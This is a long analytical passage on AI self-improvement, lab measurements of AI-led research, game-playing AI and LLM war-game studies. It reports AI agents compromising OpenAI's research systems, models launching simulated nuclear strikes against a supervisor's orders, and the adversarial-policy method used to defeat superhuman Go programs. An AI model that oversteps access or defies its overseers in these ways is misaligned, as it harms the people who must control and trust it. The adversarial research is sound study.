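### The Riemann hypothesis

Self-correction can achieve much more with a completely reliable checker. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean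 community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Without Lean, a proof of that length would be almost useless. A careful author who made one mistake per million lines would make about 17, any of which might invalidate the argument, and nobody could find them by reading. Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so a system can make many attempts, discard the failures and build on the rest without accumulating errors. A shorter version of 76,000 lines followed within days. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both versions.

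Somebody still has to make sure that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, which takes far less time than reading the proof. Lean also doesn't show which approach is promising. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

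### Programs that rewrite themselves

Correcting an answer leaves the system as it was. For self-improvement, the change has to last. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)),

where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the procedure that proposes, tests and selects changes. The number k counts the rounds. In most systems I stays the same. The improvement is recursive only when I itself gets better, and Liu and colleagues warn that a run of better and better agents doesn't prove this has happened.

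The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, comes close to that definition. Its name refers to an older proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost impossible to find for practical software, so the newer system tests its changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and the software around it, and repeats these steps:

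1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. A language model studies the agent's failures on a programming test and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent edits its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent takes the programming test.
5. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in its sample of SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. It had acquired better tools for viewing and editing files, and it now produced several solutions and chose among them. Keeping weaker agents in the archive mattered because some of them were ancestors of the best ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent making the changes never improved, and that version did worse. The comparison is direct evidence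 of recursive self-improvement, though on a small scale and only for programming.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same year, improves other programs. A person marks the part of a program that may change and writes a second program to score the results. Language models then propose edits, the scoring program tests them, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also sped up a component used in training Google's Gemini models, including the ones it runs on, and cut their training time by 1%. This feedback loop is real but weak, since at 1% per generation it would take about 69 generations to halve the training time.

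Other systems in the survey by Liu and colleagues change the model's weights. In Absolute Zero (2025), a model invents programming puzzles, solves them and learns from the results, while a computer runs the code to find the right answers. In R-Zero (2025), one copy of a model, the "Challenger", learns to write questions that a second copy, the "Solver", can only just answer. The Solver trains on whichever answer it gives most often, with no outside check. As the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of correct training answers fell from 79% to 63%.

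| System | What changed | What people controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its tools and prompts | The language model, the test and the rules for the archive |
| AlphaEvolve | The target program and, in some runs, the prompts | The goal, the scoring program and the language models |
| Absolute Zero | The model's weights | The types of puzzle, the training method and the program that runs the code |
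| R-Zero | The weights of both copies | The training method and the number of rounds |

In every row, people chose what counts as better. None of the four systems designed a new model and trained it from scratch, as building a successor would require. The nearest thing to evidence about that comes from the companies that train the largest models.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

**Code.** Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This count of lines attributed to Claude in the company's records probably understates Claude's share, since the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. But the count doesn't distinguish between code that carries out an engineer's idea and code that carries out Claude's own.

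In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in an earlier baseline period. Anthropic's introduction gives that period as 2021 to 2025, but its detailed account gives 2024. The 2024 baseline is more likely to be right. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and then climbed during 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and shrink the multiple.

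Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity. In March 2026, the company asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than they would with no AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

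With each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude has to speed up a small training program without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so a 52-fold speedup on this test does not imply one in real training. The comparisons between models and with people are more informative.

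In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant no improvement over the weak model alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

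An AI's ability to decide which experiment is worth doing is harder to test than its ability to carry one out. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

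All of these moments were human mistakes, so the percentages do not mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to the newest model, more than 68% of the researchers' decisions would have to be mistakes for it to beat them overall. With only 129 cases, each of the two main percentages has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. The improvement between models is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

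**Research led by Claude.** In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research is done by AI. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

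On this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. It at least collaborated in over 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. IT之家 reports that the share Claude led was below 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues describe a rise from 1% to 26% between March and August. The one-month difference matters little, because both accounts describe a large increase within half a year.

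It's harder to say what the 26% is a percentage of. The tasks that Claude leads may be the routine ones, which would make its share of the progress smaller than its share of the work. The task list also reflects the work people were doing in July, after AI had made some kinds of task easy enough to do more often. And Claude supplied both the evidence and the ratings.

### OpenAI's data and an outside estimate

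OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures how much AI the company's researchers use. In mid-August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures include all use, whether or not it produced a useful result. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown too.

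OpenAI reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. It also reports that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

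People can also still halt the process. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. In August, restrictions on one group of models cut those models' computing use by 59% in a week. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of that drop, so restricting one model may do little to slow a company's research overall.

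Both companies chose what to publish, so an outside estimate is valuable. A team from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If so, progress would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI and 2 times with it, so AI would make research roughly 1.7 times as fast.

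This is far below the eightfold increase in code and well below the fourfold gain that staff reported. One would expect this gap if writing code was never the main limit on progress. Anthropic has found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot easily check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of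 the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's measure of task length, which Tadepalli used to estimate the return on capability, uses no company data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the "50% time horizon". Researchers record or estimate how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly in software. They then give the tasks to an AI, fit a curve relating its success rate to task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

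Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR could only put the horizon for Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, because it was running out of long enough tasks. Even after METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, only about 30 tasks took a person eight hours or more, so the measure is least precise for the strongest systems.

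A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so it cannot be left alone to do any 12 hours of work. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row with no chance to retry, the model would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that can recognise its failures and try again would do far better, which is why self-correction matters so much for long projects.

The best systems still fail at some shorter problems. Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, note that the model fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Research debugging is unusually hard to check along the way, because a faulty training run does not always crash and may finish normally and produce a slightly worse model.

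### From checkable tasks to strategy, medicine and politics

Nearly all of these gains come from tasks with quick, clear results. By contrast, a government that joins an alliance may wait 20 years for the consequences, and historians may still disagree about whether the alliance caused them. An opponent with expertise in all four fields of premise 4 would have to be good at both kinds of task.

There is some evidence that training on checkable tasks improves other abilities. Training one small model on maths questions alone with R-Zero raised its average score by about 6.5 points on maths tests and about 7.5 points on tests of general reasoning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared two ways of teaching the same model maths. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often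 made it worse at them. Most large developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the first result is more relevant. But these tests of general reasoning are mostly exam questions with known answers, which are much closer to maths than to diplomacy.

Judging research ideas is a harder test. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. For ideas in natural language processing, it chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts, which is about the same as guessing. So a system can learn to make judgements that experts find very difficult. But this one learned from thousands of published comparisons, and there is no similar record for wars or constitutional crises.

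*When AI builds itself* argues that AI may eventually acquire research taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes. Anthropic adds that every ability it can measure has followed the same upward curve so far, including success on open-ended tasks. This is a reasonable argument against assuming a permanent barrier. But the abilities a company can measure are disproportionately those whose results can be checked, so the pattern is weak evidence about the rest.

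Part of the evidence on the other side is that the speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and maths. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on four measures of AI ability and found it on three, all concentrated in those two fields. It cautions that the result may not hold in fields where correct answers are hard to verify. The fourth measure also tests programming but showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the acceleration, so it might have missed a change.

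An AI can also pass a test without doing the job well. Chan and colleagues cite a study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, which found that the people responsible for the software would have rejected many of the AI's changes that passed the automatic tests. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability. These are the most recent results on either side, and they come from office work, where feedback is much better than in politics or war.

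Developers can try to make vague tasks easier to check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) describes a method in which another model scores an answer against a list of specific requirements. For a question about chest pain, one requirement might be that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. Training on these scores produced better answers on a medical benchmark than training on a single overall rating. The scores give the model quick feedback on whether its answer includes what doctors want, but no feedback on whether the patient recovered.

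## Contests with humans and tests of military strategy

In a game, a computer can check at once who has won, and the opponent tries to make the AI fail, as an enemy would. Game results therefore bear directly on the weakest version of "could not match", in which an AI wins a bounded contest. Whether they support a stronger version depends on how closely the game resembles a real conflict, where each side hides its forces, acts without waiting for a turn, bargains with allies and relies on equipment that can crash.

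### Chess, Go and self-play

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change and chance plays no part. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play.

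Self-play is a form of self-improvement, and it works as a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search program uses the suggestions to explore what could happen several moves ahead. It usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays both sides of a game in this way until one side wins.
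4. Training adjusts the network so that it suggests the moves the search preferred and predicts the result the game actually had.
5. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the loop starts again.

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. Training also improves part of the training process, because the search that helps train the network relies on that same network. But people wrote the training loop, and AlphaZero never changed it. Its strength at chess rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

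AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero won by judging positions better, since it examined only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

The loop needs a fast simulator and games with a clear winner. An exercise with human officers could easily take a day, and at one game a day, 44 million games would take about 120,000 years. If nobody could agree who had won, the network would have no result to learn to predict.

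### Hidden information, speed and negotiation

Poker adds hidden information. In 2019, a program called Pluribus played no-limit Texas hold'em at tables with five professionals, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at the game. Over 10,000 hands, it won about five big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, which is a very good result for a professional. Luck matters so much in poker that the standard error was about half that figure. Pluribus also learned by playing against itself, and renting the computing power would have cost about $150. It calculated how often to bluff so that its opponents could not work out its cards from its bets.

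Stratego is closer to war, at least in its theme. Each player secretly arranges an army of 40 pieces and learns the ranks of the enemy's pieces mostly by attacking them. Its game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online matches against people in 2022, but it did not surpass the best human players. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues reported a "vastly superhuman" Stratego program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

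In the video game StarCraft II, players build an economy, scout and command an army in real time. An early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals by a combined score of 10–0, but it could take in every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. One of the same professionals later beat a version that had to use the camera. The version published in 2019 had a camera and a cap on how fast it could act. It ranked above 99.8% of active players, which is excellent but falls short of clear superiority over the champions.

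Limits like these make a contest a fairer test of strategy but a less realistic test of conflict. In a real conflict, no rules would stop a hostile AI from watching the whole map or giving a thousand orders a second. The 10–0 result may therefore be the better guide to what would happen if the two sides fought without those limits.

Diplomacy adds negotiation, as seven players competing for control of Europe make private agreements that they are free to break. Meta's Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. But negotiating skill may not be the main reason for its success. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that Cicero's core planning came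 from a separate algorithm trained by reinforcement learning, and not from its language model alone. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games with people in 2024 and found that Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them.

### Races and dogfights

Physical contests test whether a program can perform well despite wind, worn batteries and imperfect sensors. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their drone-racing system, Swift, raced three human champions around a course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best time was about half a second faster than the best human time. It trained mostly in a simulator, which the researchers corrected with data from real flights.

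Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while an expert pilot needs about 220. It also had readings from motion sensors on the drone, while a pilot standing on the ground can't feel the drone move. The pilots had the advantage of cameras that sent pictures four times as often. They could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover from one. In 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of the Drone Racing League in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

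AI programs for air combat have also moved from simulators to real aircraft. In 2020, the American military research agency DARPA held a contest of simulated dogfights, fought at close range with guns only. A program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, which real sensors cannot always provide. The program also often made head-on gun attacks, which American training rules forbid because of the danger of collision.

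Three years later, an AI system flew a modified F-16 in close-range manoeuvres against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the AI's aircraft but did not need to take over during the dogfights. DARPA announced the tests in 2024 but did not disclose who won. The tests showed that AI can fly a fighter safely in such a contest, but not whether it can beat a good pilot outside a simulator.

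These results support premise 5 (knowledge becomes effective action) for fast, narrow physical skills. But in each case people supplied and fuelled the machine and chose the course or the opponent. Winning dogfights also doesn't show that a program can judge whether a war is worth fighting.

### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

A program can be far better than any human at a game and still lose to one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the attacker, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position, but could not see or change its weights. It only had to beat KataGo, which did not require becoming good at Go.

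The first attacker exploited a technicality to make KataGo end the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues blocked this method and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

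The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer. Yet ordinary human amateurs could beat the attacker, even though it beat KataGo and KataGo beat professionals.

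One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then studied the attacker's games and copied its method. Playing on a public server without computer help, the researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would expect to beat anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

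**Attempted repairs.** KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against a repaired version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of repair:

- They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had practised on many more ring positions.
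- They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to defend against it.
- They built a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual design was to blame.

They trained new attackers against each program. All of the attackers in this table used some version of the ring:

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
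|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after the first repair | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after further repair | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after further repair | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. Attackers needed more computing power, and some worked only when the program searched very little. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Still, training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used for the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 version that did not involve rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

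Since the new network design had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A player that meets only copies of itself may never see anyone exploit a mistake that they all make. AlphaStar's developers had tried to avoid this problem by training some programs to find flaws in the others. No one yet knows whether that would protect a Go program.

**Hidden weaknesses.** The flaw went unnoticed for years, although professionals used KataGo to study the game. A defence ministry whose AI adviser had never lost an exercise would have much the same kind of evidence that Go players had about KataGo. The adviser might not detect its weakness either, since KataGo estimated that it would win until almost the end of the games it lost. This is a problem for premise 1, because a system cannot correct an error that neither it nor its copies can detect.

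The ring attack also offers some comfort to anybody who might have to fight a superior machine, but training the attacker took about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, as well as unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed. A hostile AI might prevent such practice by guarding its weights and continuing to learn. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little computing, and in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. People might therefore get to use such a trick only once, although in a war that could be enough. They might also be able to practise on a different system, since the ring worked against programs that the attacker had never trained on, although much less often until people adapted it by hand.

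Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues give two reasons to expect other AI to be more vulnerable: Go has few legal moves, and its programs are further above human level than most AI is. If developers can't remove a known weakness from Go programs, they will probably find it harder to remove one from AI whose opponents can do almost anything.

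### Language models in war games

Language models can read treaties and write ultimatums, which Go programs can't, so researchers have tested them in war games, exercises in which players act as leaders in an imaginary crisis. Early studies used models that are now several generations old. In one, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All five escalated suddenly in ways that were hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. Arms races were common, but the models rarely launched nuclear strikes.

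In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for the newer GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These results don't show that the newer models played worse, because the game had no best choice and the humans and models never played each other.

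Members of the simulated teams also hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. The president's priorities were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Lamparth and colleagues found that adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied that users can control much of this behaviour. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. Adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions, asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted, cut its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. These figures come from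 ten runs of each version of one small model, and newer models may respond differently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce the danger in that study.

**Payne's nuclear crises.** *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed simulation so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

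The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of a rule that sometimes made a move more extreme by accident.

The results largely reversed in games with deadlines. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

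Some of the play was skilful. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but in 60% to 70% of its more aggressive moves it went further than announced. In other games the models understood their opponents but still misjudged them. In one, Claude was close to total victory a turn before the deadline and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, and GPT-5.2 won by threatening a strategic nuclear attack.

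The rules explain some of the aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear weapons damaged both armies, but the victory conditions did not count dead civilians or ruined cities. These rules gave a model playing to win good reason to escalate and no reason to concede. The results show that these models will escalate when a game rewards it, and that their restraint can disappear under pressure. They do not establish what the models would advise a real president. Because no humans played, they also do not establish whether the models could outwit a human leader.

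**Sensitivity to language.** Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a fictional war. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In a separate test where its side was already winning, telling it to reason in Japanese while keeping the other instructions in English reduced launches from 93% to 37%. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. Each figure comes from 30 runs, and the instructions presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

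In the largest study, models were much more cautious. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to scenarios written by experts. In scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap between the two sets of figures arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of the games would have included at least one use, so a low rate of dangerous advice per question can still be alarming in a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from rules that rewarded escalation and from opponents who retaliated.

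The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because real states have different nuclear policies. Pluribus also varied its decisions, but in proportions that had proved effective in self-play. Nobody has shown that varying their answers helps these models, and a government that received a different recommendation each time it asked would have trouble using any of them.

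None of these studies put a language model against a team of experienced human strategists and recorded who won, which is the evidence that the argument about an unmatched opponent most needs. They measure how aggressive and consistent the models are, but hardly ever how good they are at strategy. Elbaum and Panter note that their version of the game had no way to tell whether a country had achieved its aims. Payne's game does have winners, but all the players are models.

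### Practising for war

Many strategists doubt that success in games would carry over to war, because war has no fixed rules, little reliable data and no chance to run the same campaign again. In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, Zweibelson (2023) criticises the habit of calling new weapons "game-changing", since the metaphor assumes that the enemy follows shared rules and patterns. Zweibelson gives the example of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! but would have been useless after one rule change until programmers adjusted it. An enemy in war, unlike an opponent in Go, can also use bribery or cut off the electricity.

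The data are poor as well. Rivera and colleagues used a simulation partly because detailed records of real crises are rare. Payne notes that nuclear weapons have existed for 80 years, but no country has used them in a crisis between great powers. Nobody can rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis with an air strike instead of the blockade to find out whether Kennedy chose well.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine raises a more radical doubt. It discusses the AI researcher Mark Bishop's argument that computation can never produce understanding, so AI systems will always be prone to stupid and possibly catastrophic mistakes. Its examples include KataGo's defeat and a military system that failed to detect marines who approached it by somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes. The article takes no position on whether Bishop is right. His expectation that machines would remain unable to carry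 knowledge from one field to another has held up poorly, since a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and play a war game whose rules it has just read. That also answers Zweibelson's point about Watson. Bishop's expectation of strange mistakes has held up better, as the repaired Go programs show.

The usual reply is that human commanders face the same limits. No living general has fought a nuclear war, and few have commanded in more than one or two large conventional wars. They too learn from incomplete histories and from exercises with artificial rules. Zweibelson, who takes the limits of current AI seriously, also describes human decision-making as regularly faulty. A future AI might develop ways of fighting that humans could not understand. To win, an AI would only have to handle the uncertainty better than its opponent, and as Grace observed, even a small lead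 can be valuable in a contest.

This reply counts against the claim that AI can never be good at strategy, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AI would be far better at it than people. AlphaZero became superior by playing millions of games with reliable results, which war does not provide. Without them, an AI has to generalise from a few cases, as humans do, and there is no evidence that it does this better than experienced officers.

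An AI could make up the difference by practising in a simulator, but it would learn whatever the simulator rewarded. A program that trained by self-play on Payne's rules would probably learn to win by out-escalating the other side. It might become unbeatable at that game and still lead a real country to ruin. Human officers can also learn bad habits from unrealistic exercises, though they take part in far fewer of them.

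The objection also applies to some parts of war more than others. Flying, aiming and planning supply routes allow fast practice with clear results, as does breaking into computer networks, where agents can train on copies. In those areas, an AI may well become as dominant as AlphaZero was at chess. A strategist has very little to practise on when predicting whether an ally will keep its promise or whether a population will go on fighting after its capital falls. The United States lost the Vietnam War even though it won nearly every large battle it fought there.

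## Experiments on knowledge of the human body

Medicine offers far more practice than grand strategy does. Doctors have treated millions of people with the same illnesses and recorded who recovered, and a biologist can repeat a failed cell experiment the next week. An AI should therefore find it easier to become an expert on the body than on wars and alliances, although it would get results from cells and patients much more slowly than from a chess program.

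Premise 4 has to cover medicine and biology broadly, including how diseases develop, how the immune system responds and how drugs work. The argument includes anatomy because an opponent that knows the body's structure knows which parts the body cannot do without. But anatomy alone would give an AI very little advantage, since anyone can buy a textbook, and surgeons, who know the subject thoroughly, have no special power over other people. An AI with the broader knowledge could heal people and so win their trust, or it could cause harm.

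Researchers test models' knowledge of the human body by asking them written questions, having them work out why a laboratory experiment failed, and running trials in which people attempt real tasks with or without AI. Models score very well on the written questions, but using them has helped people much less with laboratory work.

### Written questions and troubleshooting

Language models pass medical examinations easily. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of how models reason about science, reports that DeepSeek-R1 got 96% on China's national medical licensing examination. It also describes a test of 27 leading models on eight sets of biology questions, in which several models matched or beat experts on at least two sets. Such questions have settled answers, many of which appear in the books and websites the models learned from.

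The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is harder to pass from memory. Virologists wrote its questions about things that go wrong in practical work with viruses, and left out plainly hazardous material. Each question lists statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. According to *Reasoning4Sciences*, expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

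The scoring may exaggerate the difference in knowledge. Suppose a question has six statements, and getting one right doesn't affect the chance of getting another right. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will judge all six correctly on 0.78⁶, or about 23%, of questions. Someone who judges 87% correctly will do so on about 43%. So o3 could have doubled the experts' score with a modest advantage on each statement. Luck is a less likely explanation, because a score near 44% on the 279 questions in the current version of the test has a margin of error of about six points either way.

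According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions. The images in many of the other questions are therefore not the main reason for the experts' low score.

### Trials on a computer

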